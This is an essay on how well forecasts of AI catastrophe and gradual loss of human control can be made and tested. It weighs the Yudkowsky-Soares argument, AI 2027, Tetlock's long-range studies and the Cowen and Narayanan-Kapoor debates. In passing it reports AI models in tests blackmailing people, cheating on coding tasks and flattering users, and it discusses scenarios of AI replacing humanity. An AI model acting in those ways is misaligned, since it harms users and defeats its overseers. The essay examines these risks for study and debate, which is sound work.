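People sometimes predict an outcome confidently without knowing how it will come about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish between predicting when and how something will happen, which is hard, and predicting where it will end, which is easy. Someone who drops an ice cube into hot water can't predict where each molecule will go but can be sure that the ice will melt. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they add that nobody can foresee the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but anyone can foresee that it will beat a human.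 They think it is just as easy to predict that an AI much more capable than people would destroy humanity.

These examples rest on different kinds of knowledge. The prediction about the ice rests on physics. Suppose somebody puts 20 grams of ice at its melting point into 200 grams of water at 80°C. Melting the ice takes about 6,700 joules of heat, and the water would release about 67,000 joules in cooling to the freezing point, so all the ice melts however the molecules move. With the amounts reversed, the hot water could melt only about a tenth of the ice. We can predict these outcomes confidently because conservation of energy accounts for all the heat in the glass.

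An end state can seem easy to predict because the forecaster has left something out. Ricardo thought he could predict an end to economic growth, but the British economy was not a closed system. Coal brought in energy that he had left out of his argument.

Predicting that Stockfish will win requires knowing something about its opponent. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used chess ratings to estimate their own chance of beating Stockfish 14 at 1 in 1.3 million. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten, so this estimate corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. The exact sequence of moves hardly matters because Stockfish responds to each surprise by searching for another way to win. A thermostat similarly corrects changes in a room's temperature, so a person can predict the temperature without predicting when the heating will come on.

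The prediction about Stockfish depends on well-known facts. Stockfish aims to win, ratings from many games measure its strength, the rules fix what each side may do, and both sides start with equal pieces. titotal also asks how large a handicap would change the result. Stockfish could not beat anybody with only its king, so skill is only part of what decides a contest. An AI in conflict with people would have no such rating or agreed starting position, and its power would depend partly on what people had already let it control.

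Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a future AI would want, but they argue that they don't need to, because almost any goal would lead a powerful AI to take resources that people need. It could do this without hating people, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat without hating orangutans. Their prediction therefore depends on the claim that training is very unlikely to produce an AI whose aims leave room for human welfare.

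### Selection without anybody in charge

An end state can also be predictable because only some competitors survive. In a 1950 example from the economist Armen Alchian, thousands of travelers leave Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving later. The travelers don't need to be clever or even know about the gas stations. But the prediction fails if they carry enough fuel, or if somebody opens a gas station on another road.

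Selection can support good forecasts about events that nobody could describe in detail. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that people who took too little of it would make their microbes resistant. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to penicillin at one London hospital rose from about 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. Fleming had named no strain or date, and he was partly wrong about the cause. Most of the hospital's resistant bacteria belonged to strains that could already destroy penicillin and spread once the drug had killed their competitors, so his remedy of full doses probably would not have stopped them. His general forecast still came true within three years, because resistant microbes outlast the others wherever people use the drug heavily.

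Hayek argued that selection among institutions favors markets, which regularly displace other ways of organizing an economy, unless governments suppress them, because they use knowledge that no single planner can gather. The claim usefully states a condition that would block the effect, but the condition is too flexible. A defender can dismiss any lasting alternative to the market by saying that some government must be propping it up. The kibbutzim, Israeli communities that traditionally shared income equally, offer a fairer test because members could leave and communities could vote to change their rules. Most had introduced differences in pay by about 2010. That fits Hayek's claim, but equal sharing had lasted for decades first, so this kind of selection can be very slow.

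Yudkowsky and Soares also use selection when they write about the distant future. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, argues that most matter will eventually serve somebody's purposes, because a single species or AI that spreads between stars would be enough to start the process if nothing stopped it. They say this is easier to predict than who will do it or why.

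A gradual-decline account has to rely mainly on selection. It includes no single AI that aims at control and corrects for every obstacle, so the comparison with Stockfish doesn't apply. No physical law determines how much influence voters will have, either. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labor might begin to neglect them even without competition, but the forecast also has to explain why people who notice the neglect don't reverse it. Christiano and Clarke both give the usual answer, that competition penalizes anyone who holds back.

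For that answer to support an end state, organizations that give more decisions to AI must do better than those that don't, and either outlast them or persuade them to do the same. The advantage must also continue even when it harms people. In the early nineteenth century, British mills had lower costs if they employed small children. In 1833, Parliament banned textile mills, except silk mills, from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. Mills still competed, but almost none could legally gain an advantage this way. Ricardo's warning that capital would leave a country that discouraged machines suggests why a similar rule for AI might have to cover several countries.

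### The charge that nothing could count against the forecast

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory. They object to the claim about motives, not to the examples of the ice cube and the chess program. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an AI that can already destroy humanity. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should also imply something about existing systems, and they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future, superhuman ones.

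Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users excessively. They say we should expect such behavior if training produces alien motives, but not if it is easy to make AI kind. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are very human. An AI that learned its motives from human writing might show all three, so they think the evidence supports human-like motives at least as well as alien ones.

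Barnett and colleagues' stronger complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares say it reveals little about an AI's motives, because companies train AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Sharing cookies is compatible with many motives, but that is no reason to believe in the murderous one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the coworker hasn't been trained to seem friendly. But if a theory's defenders count bad behavior as evidence for it and don't count good behavior against it, they need to say what good behavior would count against it.

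One reader of their essay objected that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems. That could be true. A logical argument can show that a danger is possible before anyone has seen it. But it can show that the danger is likely only if its premises are true, and some of those premises are about how training works now.

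"Unfalsifiable" is still too strong, because evidence can test a theory against one rival without testing it against another. The evidence about blackmail and cheating counts against the theory that AI is easy to make kind, but it doesn't distinguish alien motives from human ones. Barnett and colleagues also mention evidence that might. When people give current models inputs designed to confuse them, the models act in ways that are hard to think of as human. They dismiss this because future systems probably won't face such inputs all the time. That is a reasonable argument about how dangerous the strange behavior is, but an odd reason to ignore it as evidence about what the systems are like.

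### A test for mechanisms

From here on, a mechanism counts as checkable if somebody who proposes it does four things:

1. Names what changes.
2. Says by what steps the change moves something else, and in which direction.
3. Says what would block the effect.
4. Derives an observation that a rival account makes less likely.

Nothing on the list requires a date, a company or the text of a law. The list includes the direction because of Elster's examples, and the blocker because without it a forecaster can explain away any failure. An observation should change someone's mind only if it favors one account over another, and how much it should do so depends on its likelihood ratio.

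Four older forecasts do unequally well:

| Forecast | What changes | Steps and direction | What would block it | Observation to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo on the end of growth | Population grows while land stays fixed | Farmers use worse fields, so rents take more and profits fall | Imported grain | A falling rate of profit |
| Fleming on penicillin | People take doses too small to kill every microbe | Resistant microbes survive and multiply, so the drug works less often | Full doses | More resistance where people underdose |
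| McLuhan on newspapers | Another easy source of classified ads appears | Advertisers leave and newspapers fold | Nothing named | Papers losing money even where they keep their readers |
| Eliot on machines | Machines repair and reproduce themselves | People use their abilities less, grow feeble and lose out to machines | Nothing named | None before the decline is well under way |

Ricardo's forecast passes all four parts of the test and was still wrong, while McLuhan's was largely right even though it lacks a blocker. Readers can use the test to decide where to look for evidence, but not which forecasts to believe.

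## What does a forecast gain and lose by leaving out detail?

Christiano thought that any precise vision of catastrophe was very unlikely to come true, and arithmetic supports him. Adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more probable. Suppose a story of AI-driven decline has ten details, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent (0.9^10). With twenty such details, it is about 12 percent.

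Adding details lowers a forecast's probability less when the details depend on one another, as they do in a good story. If the first of ten details has a 90 percent chance, and each later one has a 99 percent chance once the earlier ones have come true, the whole story has a chance of about 82 percent.

Leaving details open makes a forecast more probable. An event with a 1 percent chance each year, independent of other years, has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century. So a forecast that humans will lose control of their institutions at some time, by some route, must be more probable than any one account of how they lose it.

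### An experiment on professional forecasters

People often judge a story to be more probable when it has more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

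An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every case where both happen. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both. They made the same mistake about oil, giving a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

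*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that each group saw only one version, so the forecasters can't have compared the two and taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". A better objection is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and no individual forecaster broke a rule of probability. The experiment can't exclude this. Either way, the forecasters' estimates depended on whether someone had supplied a plausible cause. People may therefore believe a vivid account of decline too readily and a bare one not readily enough.

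The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent made the mistake. It is harder to think in frequencies about a historical change that has never happened, because there are no cases to count.

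### The cost of predicting nothing in particular

A forecaster who only wanted to be right would do best with an empty forecast. Tversky and Kahneman give the example "Inflation will continue so long as prices rise", which is certain to be true but gives no information. They note that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation may be worth more than a forecast of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

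Vagueness also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose a person gives a gradual-decline account a 20 percent chance of being true and a rival account the other 80 percent. Some observation is 80 percent likely if the decline account is true and 40 percent likely if the rival is true. In 100 such cases, the decline account is true in 20, and the observation appears in 16 of those. The rival is true in 80, and the observation appears in 32 of those. A person who sees the observation should therefore give the decline account a 16 in 48 chance of being true, or 33 percent.

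| How likely the decline account makes the observation | How likely the rival makes it | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the account is so vague that the observation is no more likely under it than under its rival, so belief stays at 20 percent whatever happens. The forecaster avoids embarrassment but gains no support. In the first row, three such observations, if independent, would raise belief from 20 percent to 67 percent.

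A forecaster can therefore safely leave out a detail if the account still makes some observations more likely than rival accounts do. Adding "in London by 1948" to Fleming's warning about penicillin would have made it less likely to come true and hardly a better test of his idea. But if he had warned only that medicine would run into difficulties, without linking resistance to the use of the drug, Barber's hospital records could not have supported him.

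### Why write a story that is probably false?

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has written two of the best-known detailed stories about AI. In an interview with Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026), he grants that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, but he thinks such stories are useful alongside ordinary forecasts.

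Writing down every step of a forecast exposes its assumptions. The writer may find that a possibility that seemed crazy consists of reasonable steps, or that the story has plot holes that can't be fixed. Writing also raises new questions. Kokotajlo says he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when his story reached a year in which huge numbers of people were talking to them.

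A story can also show that an outcome is feasible, which is what Roger wanted from a caricature scenario. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, though they warn strongly against using them to estimate probabilities. A coherent story with a 1 percent chance of coming true refutes the claim that decline is impossible, but it doesn't show that decline is likely. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people find a chain of likely steps more convincing than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reader of a story about decline may therefore underestimate how many things could interrupt the decline.

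Finally, other people can score a detailed forecast. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that vague wording often makes old forecasts hard or impossible to score. One forecast it lists, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which anyone can compare with the real figure of about 6.1 billion.

The method in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is to write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then estimate how much faster or slower they are moving than it predicted. The story doesn't have to come true as a whole for this to work.

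### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The piece is a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026, so its forecasts reach from a few months to about five years ahead.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The scorer spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and had the impression that the technical predictions did better than those about society.

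Kokotajlo's own review gives the same impression. He had expected developers in 2025 to lose interest in making models bigger and to work on "bureaucracies", in which several AI systems call on one another and check one another's work. That is a good description of the AI agents that followed. But he thought developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. So a forecast of a capability can be right even when the forecaster is wrong about how developers will build it.

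His forecasts about institutions were less accurate. He foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China, but as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, he put them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship from 2024 onward to divide the internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this.

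That forecast did have a mechanism. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought many technology companies leaned left and moderated posts accordingly. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, which would drive their opponents to build their own platforms. Instead, the companies moderated less, and some began supporting Donald Trump. Under the four-part test, he had left out something that could block the effect. The forecast is still hard to score, because the people who run bot networks and the platforms that could measure them publish little. Kokotajlo says the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he predicted or close to zero.

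In 2021 many people wrote about the future of AI, and readers returned to this essay because its predictions had done well. Its score is therefore better evidence about Kokotajlo than about detailed stories in general.

### "AI 2027" and the longshots

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2027", a story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each speeding up the research that produces the next. AI automates coding and then becomes superhuman in every field, mostly during 2027. In the darker of two endings, AI has replaced humanity by 2035.

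The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he argues that the story depends on a series of unlikely events. He supposes that it has eight critical steps, each with an independent 5 percent chance of happening. The chance that all eight happen is then about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

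This number means very little. Marcus made up the 5 percent, and the steps are clearly not independent, because an AI that is very good at AI research makes the later breakthroughs more likely. If the first step has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 1 percent. My figures are no better founded than his, but they show that his result comes mostly from assuming independence. Marcus's calculation also covers only this particular story. People could lose control of AI by another route, or by the same route ten years later.

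Marcus's complaint that the story lacks a causal mechanism is more serious, though part of it is a demand for detail. He objects that Agent-3, the third system, depends on breakthroughs that nobody explains. If MacIntyre was right, nobody can fully explain a radically new idea before somebody has it. But Marcus also asks a question about mechanism: how would training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, make an AI good at problems without them, such as predicting the effects of a tariff? An author could try to answer that without inventing anything.

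Marcus's own forecasts had mixed results. He doubted that agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, a forecast of eight months or less. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI was by then helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. He also thought agents would probably remain demonstrations for years, but by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

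In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on numerical measures had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. It had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Counting all fifteen numerical predictions equally, seven of which concerned computing power, gives 75 percent.

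The group also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but it was grading its own work, and it admits that some were already true when the story came out. Those give the story almost no support, since any rival account would have included them. More importantly, the grades cover eight months of technical and commercial progress in 2025, which is only weak evidence about the story's forecasts of who ends up in control in 2027 and later.

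### Forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has made forecasts of his own, reviewed eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that progress by then had run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in "AI 2027", which makes that story one of the more accurate forecasts.

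| Forecast | When people made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| "AI 2027": the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | April 2025 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
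| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median): AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | December 2024 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread the scores. On such tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can rise quickly.

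These misses are related, because if AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat their forecasts on many tests at once. But AI did not beat every forecast. A survey at the start of 2025 asked people to forecast that year's AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half the questions covered tests related to AI research and the other half covered real-world effects. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best was 81. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, though, by about half.

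Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. This was a fairly easy forecast, since large economies rarely change much in a year or two. But it shows that forecasts of AI capabilities and forecasts of economic effects are only loosely connected. Someone who had known in advance that AI would score 94 percent on FrontierMath might well have made a worse prediction about jobs.

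### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

The forecasts above covered short periods or concerned technology. The best evidence on forecasts of political change over decades comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing political experts' predictions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

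Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance of being right.

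They scored each answer by taking the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, and squaring it. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The averages were:

| Subject and time ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
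| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In forecasts covering 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72 percent to cases where a country went nuclear and 9 percent to cases where none did. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, confirms that borders were harder to forecast. It scores forecasters on how reliably they gave higher probabilities to cases that changed than to cases that didn't, with 1 as a perfect score. Nuclear specialists scored 0.97 even at 25 years, while the best score for borders was 0.86, at only five years.

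One forecaster's explanation from 1997 shows what the nuclear specialists knew. The forecaster reasoned that many states could build a bomb but that strong pressures deterred them, and that sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. The forecaster judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away, and that Israel and the United States would make it difficult to build a bomb in the Middle East. India and Pakistan carried out tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The forecaster had described a cause, the direction in which it pushed and what could block it, without naming the particular government that would order a test or the date.

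Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists did better because the engineering of bombs is much better understood than the causes of border changes. If that is right, it favors the limited reading, since people who understood the mechanism could forecast decades ahead without much detail. But two subjects are not enough to establish this. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, two of which, Pakistan and North Korea, count twice, once for each year of the survey. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero.

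The study is less useful for events without precedent, such as a permanent loss of human control. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the yearly risk was 5 percent or almost nothing. Both groups put the chance within 100 years at about 40 percent, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those longer forecasts.

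Tetlock and colleagues propose that people who disagree about long-range forecasting agree on a study in advance and write down how likely they think each result is. In their example, skeptics give a 10 percent chance that the study will find a sizable advantage for experts when forecasting more than 25 years ahead, and optimists give it 50 percent. If the study finds that advantage, the likelihood ratio is five, so someone who started out evenly split between the two camps should be about 83 percent confident in the optimists. Believers in gradual decline and their critics could do the same without agreeing on a story.

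## Does the same history support optimism, or doing nothing, just as well?

The unforeseeability reply uses the history of technology to defend people who forecast decline. The economist Tyler Cowen used the same history against people who forecast catastrophe, and concluded that the world should go ahead with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used it to explain why nobody needs to look very far ahead. All three arguments rest on the premise that people on the eve of a great technological change could see little of what was coming, so that premise alone can't explain why they lead to such different advice.

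### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) states the reply's historical premise about as plainly as anything published. Cowen wrote that nobody had much idea of the changes ahead when the printing press or the fossil-fuel era began, and that people can't predict even the medium-term results of such radical technologies. He was answering Yudkowsky and others who expect AI to kill everyone, but his argument applies equally to a slow loss of control.

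He concluded that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". His reasoning seems to be that the future could go in a huge number of ways and nobody has good grounds for picking one. On this view, extinction is one distant possibility among many, and describing it in detail doesn't make it likelier than the rest.

Cowen also explained why intelligent people argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and easier to describe. People who imagine the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they discuss it, because they find it harder and harder to see how the parts of a working society would fit together.

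Cowen's best point is that long discussion may make people pessimistic whether or not disaster is coming. If so, their pessimism has a likelihood ratio of about one and is no evidence of disaster. A person in 1800 who learned that machines would do most farm work could easily have pictured laborers losing their jobs, but not the electricians and programmers who came later. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that if two centuries of new technology had kept raising unemployment, only a small and shrinking group of workers would be left. Similarly, people who write about gradual decline can see which supports of democracy AI might remove, but not the replacements that somebody might invent. Still, a bias toward pessimism doesn't make the pessimists' conclusion false, and Cowen had no measure of how strong the bias is.

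Cowen supports research on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures, but he thought the world should "take the plunge" on AI. He argued that most living Americans have known only physical safety and fairly slow technological change, and that this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. He thought that if Americans held back, they would lose the benefits and might face a Chinese version of the same problem. He saw no prospect of an international agreement.

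Cowen predicted that AI would prolong American dominance and that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee medium-term outcomes has no obvious basis for either prediction, yet his case for going ahead depends on them much more than on the example of the printing press.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write "AI 2027", replied to Cowen within days. His *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) names the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. The label is a little unfair to Cowen, who never promised that it would be fine. Alexander then considered three other versions of the argument, looking for a better one.

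One version of the argument for optimism starts from a low base rate, since inventions have rarely or never killed off humanity. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would call it harmless because no starship has ever hurt anyone. The base rate also depends on what people count. Counting a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of them fatal to humanity, gives a rate near zero, while counting about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one gives a rate near 100 percent. People need an argument for preferring one count, and Cowen hadn't given any.

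Another version of the argument relies on counting scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. If somebody lists a hundred scenarios and everyone dies in only one of them, the risk appears to be 1 percent. Inventing another hundred harmless scenarios would halve that figure without changing anything about the ship.

The last version treats anything unproved as having no chance of being true. Alexander compared this to doctors' reassurances in early 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, though nobody had yet studied the question.

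The strongest objection to Cowen's argument is about counting scenarios. Suppose there are 200 possible scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. Each is unlikely, as Cowen said. If humans lose control in 60 of them, the chance of losing control is 30 percent, and if they lose it in two, the chance is 1 percent. Cowen's premise is true in both cases. A gradual-decline account is a claim about the whole group of scenarios, so the improbability of each one isn't evidence against it.

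But Alexander made a similar mistake at the end. He wrote that a person with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. By that rule, someone who knows nothing about bloxors should give 50 percent each to their being entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, which adds up to 150 percent. The result depends on how you divide the possibilities. If the only two are that humans keep control or lose it, each gets 50 percent, but each gets 33 percent if you list a small group of people taking control separately, as Roger would want. Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was also 33 percent, but he said he had reached it by thinking hard about the question, and he didn't claim that uncertainty required it.

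Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also disputed the history. He thought a person could have made good broad predictions in 1440, or even about fire. Someone might have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. That forecast gives a direction but almost no detail. But Mowshowitz wrote it knowing how things had turned out, so it shows only that someone could have stated such a forecast.

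He also argued that the Earth suits people because human intelligence has shaped it without any intelligent opposition. Once machines more capable than people shape it instead, he expects most outcomes to be terrible by his values, even if many of the detailed assumptions turn out wrong. He would happily adopt Cowen's attitude toward ordinary tools, including the AI of 2023.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel says, as part of a different argument, that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, each open or shut, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ has them all shut, yet airliners fly with every window shut. Counting possible designs predicts little unless we know how people choose among them. Mowshowitz's conclusion could still be right, but it has to rest on a claim about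 mechanisms, namely what companies, governments and training methods select for.

So the two replies show that "nobody knows" doesn't justify "go ahead", but they don't show that agnosticism is wrong or that the risk is high. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* tries to go further by pointing out that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are now worried. Their record deserves some weight on what AI will be able to do, but less on institutions, where Kokotajlo's forecasts did much worse than his technical ones.

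### Narayanan and Kapoor's horizon

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products, and people and organizations need more time to adopt them. In the world they describe, people stay in control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing share of human work.

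"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to predict what will follow the world it describes. It says that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world and prepare for it, but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". It argues that when the world it describes arrives, people will be better able to foresee what comes next.

This is a more careful use of the precedent than Cowen's, because it separates an outline of industrial society from inventions that nobody had made, and it has some historical support. Nobody in the 1760s could have said much about computers, but by the late 1830s Charles Babbage was designing a general-purpose mechanical one, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested in print that such a machine might compose music. Waiting seventy years made the forecast far easier and did no harm, since nobody built a working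 general-purpose computer for another century.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more skeptical about forecasts of AI's social effects than about forecasts of its technical ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They call the social effects of the next three to five years "anyone's guess". They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments. When the "AI 2027" team asked them for concrete scenarios for 2035 or 2045, they answered that human choices could lead to radically different futures.

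This is hard to square with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people will remain in control. If nobody can guess the social effects of AI five years ahead, a forecast that institutions will keep control of it is as open to doubt as a forecast that they will lose it. They also argue that adoption is slow and that people can intervene at many points. Their forecast has to rest on that argument rather than on the industrial precedent.

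Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that roughly 50 to 100 years separated industrialization from electrification, whereas they expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They argued that even a crisis a century away would justify some early work, because people so often regret starting late, as with climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in big cities.

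These examples support the narrower claim that ignoring a known mechanism does harm, because in each case people could explain the cause of the trouble long before it became severe, as Fleming did with penicillin resistance. The list also includes only regrets, so it leaves out preparations that were wasted. One example even counts against precaution. The group wishes earlier generations had not "sabotaged" nuclear power, but many who opposed it believed they were protecting the future from accidents and waste.

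The reply is stronger on what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, those whose true probability might turn out to be zero. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers never intended, and say nobody has a useful reference class or a precise model for estimating its probability. The AI Futures Project points out that they treat the erosion of social trust, democratic backsliding and concentration of power as real concerns, though nobody has a precise model of those either. Anyone who takes democratic backsliding seriously without such a model can't dismiss an account of gradual decline merely because it lacks one.

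By November 2026 the normal-technology view had changed somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said they rarely discussed that prospect because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the AI systems. Their new research group, STABL, plans to test AI agents regularly on long, open-ended research tasks. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

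Early warning makes sense for people who can't see far ahead if there is enough time between the warning and the harm. In the industrial analogy, that gap is generations long. The new plan to keep testing for self-improving AI suggests less confidence that the gap will be that long.

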